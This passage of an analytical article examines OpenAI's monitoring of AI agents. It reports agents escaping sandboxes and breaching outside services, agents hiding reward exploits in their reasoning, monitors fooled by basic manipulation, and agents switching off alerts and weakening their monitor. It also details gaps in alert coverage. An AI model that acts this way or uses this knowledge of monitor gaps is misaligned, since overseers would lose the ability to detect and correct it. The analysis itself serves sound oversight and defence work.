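Monitoring for customers is more limited. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged cases from outside the company to its own human reviewers, partly to protect privacy. Where the product allows it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

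### A replayed incident and a live one

OpenAI tested the new system by running it on the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to the Tribune, the company believes this would have given staff time to intervene well before the agents could reach outside services.

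The replay shows that the system can recognise this behaviour, which is a minimum requirement for a useful monitor. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring because of this incident and already knew what had happened in it. The people who wrote the automatic checks on factory models had likewise already studied one mistake, and the checks caught every case of it but missed most other mistakes. A new incident might involve behaviour that nobody at OpenAI has seen.

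One success is also weak evidence about the miss rate. Even if the replay had been a fair test on an unknown case, catching one incident out of one would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%, by the formula behind the rule of three. The reported result omits how many false alarms the same settings would have raised on harmless evaluations.

The biggest doubt is whether staff would act on an alert in time. The replay measures only when an alert would have arrived, and staff who received an alert in June decided to let the evaluation run. Diario TI reports that, outside the training of the most advanced models, alerts to human responders work only during office hours, and that they are switched off for internal Codex traffic. If the office-hours limit applies to evaluations like the one in July, an alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning, which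 is longer than the 30 hours indicated by the replay. OpenAI can set some critical alerts to pause the work automatically, which would remove the dependence on office hours.

The incident in September is better evidence because the monitor was checking a live training run and nobody knew beforehand what it would find. A model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days and strengthened their containment.

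Eighteen minutes is fast for a human response, but an agent that takes an action every ten seconds would take 108 in that time. The company needs to block actions that do immediate damage before they happen, with the monitor as a second line of defence.

September's alert is a single case, and it became known because the monitor caught it. An escape that the monitor missed would be known only if someone else found it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents and is searching vast quantities of data to find out how far the breaches went. Testing how many of those cases the October system would have flagged would be much more informative than one replay, particularly if someone outside the company selected the cases.

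All the response times come from OpenAI, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. OpenAI's other tests include simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and attempts by testers to defeat the monitors. In December, OpenAI described auditor agents that repeatedly change a task or its environment to provoke misconduct, adapting to what they find. The agents can produce failures too rare to turn up in ordinary use, and staff can test whether the safeguards detect them. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misconduct and that findings from its own researchers' work may not apply elsewhere.

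### The strongest model, or a different one?

OpenAI's March system relied mainly on the company's strongest model, but other models, some of them older, also reviewed the same work. Anthropic uses monitors that are weaker than the models they watch, according to Diario TI.

A strong monitor is more likely to understand what a strong agent is doing. If an agent writes subtle code that gives it more access than it needs, a weaker model may read every line without noticing the effect. The exam study is consistent with this, since the model that knew more of the answers was the better judge.

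Similar language models tend to make the same mistakes and to judge each other leniently, which is an argument against using one to monitor another. With agents, a further worry is that a model inclined to hide misconduct might also hide it when acting as the monitor. OpenAI's researchers have answered that the misconduct they see comes mostly from an excessive drive to complete the task. That is a fair reason to use the strongest model as the monitor for now, because such a drive gives it no obvious motive to protect the agent. But the evidence for this explanation comes largely from the monitors themselves, which would be especially unlikely to reveal a motive they shared.

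Weaker monitors can be easy to manipulate. David Rein of METR tested part of Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in March and found that very basic attempts at manipulation fooled the monitors. His test doesn't show whether stronger monitors would have resisted.

Using both kinds of monitor seems sensible if the second catches runs that the first misses. A company can test this as it would for any second monitor. Cost limits how many monitors can review everything. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that classifiers that check outputs in real time can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model.

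No choice of reviewer fully solves the problem if the chain of thought becomes less informative, because old and new monitors both lose evidence. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misconduct from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, compared with earlier models. Network logs don't depend on what the agent writes about itself, so layer 3 becomes more valuable as the reasoning becomes less informative.

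Training can make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting misconduct. If a model receives a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it can raise its reward by behaving better or by leaving the misconduct out of its reasoning. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in the reward while hiding this in their reasoning. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example, and keeps the example in the training data. This preserves the evidence the monitor relies on, but if the misconduct earned a high reward, the training still reinforces it. Developers then have to correct the behaviour another way, such as by fixing the task that rewarded it.

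### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during two coding tasks, according to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026). Whatever the cause, a monitored system should not control its monitor, so an agent's permissions should exclude the monitor's code and settings, the logs the monitor reads and the channel that carries its alerts. The same rule protects a historical record from the team whose model is checked against it, but the rule is more urgent for an agent, which can use any permission it has within seconds.

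The rule is awkward to apply when agents write much of a company's software, because the monitoring system is also software that somebody has to maintain. An agent can still propose a change, as long as a person who understands the monitor approves it and the agent can't put it into effect alone. After each change, staff should run the monitor on a few recorded cases of misconduct and confirm that the alerts still reach a person.
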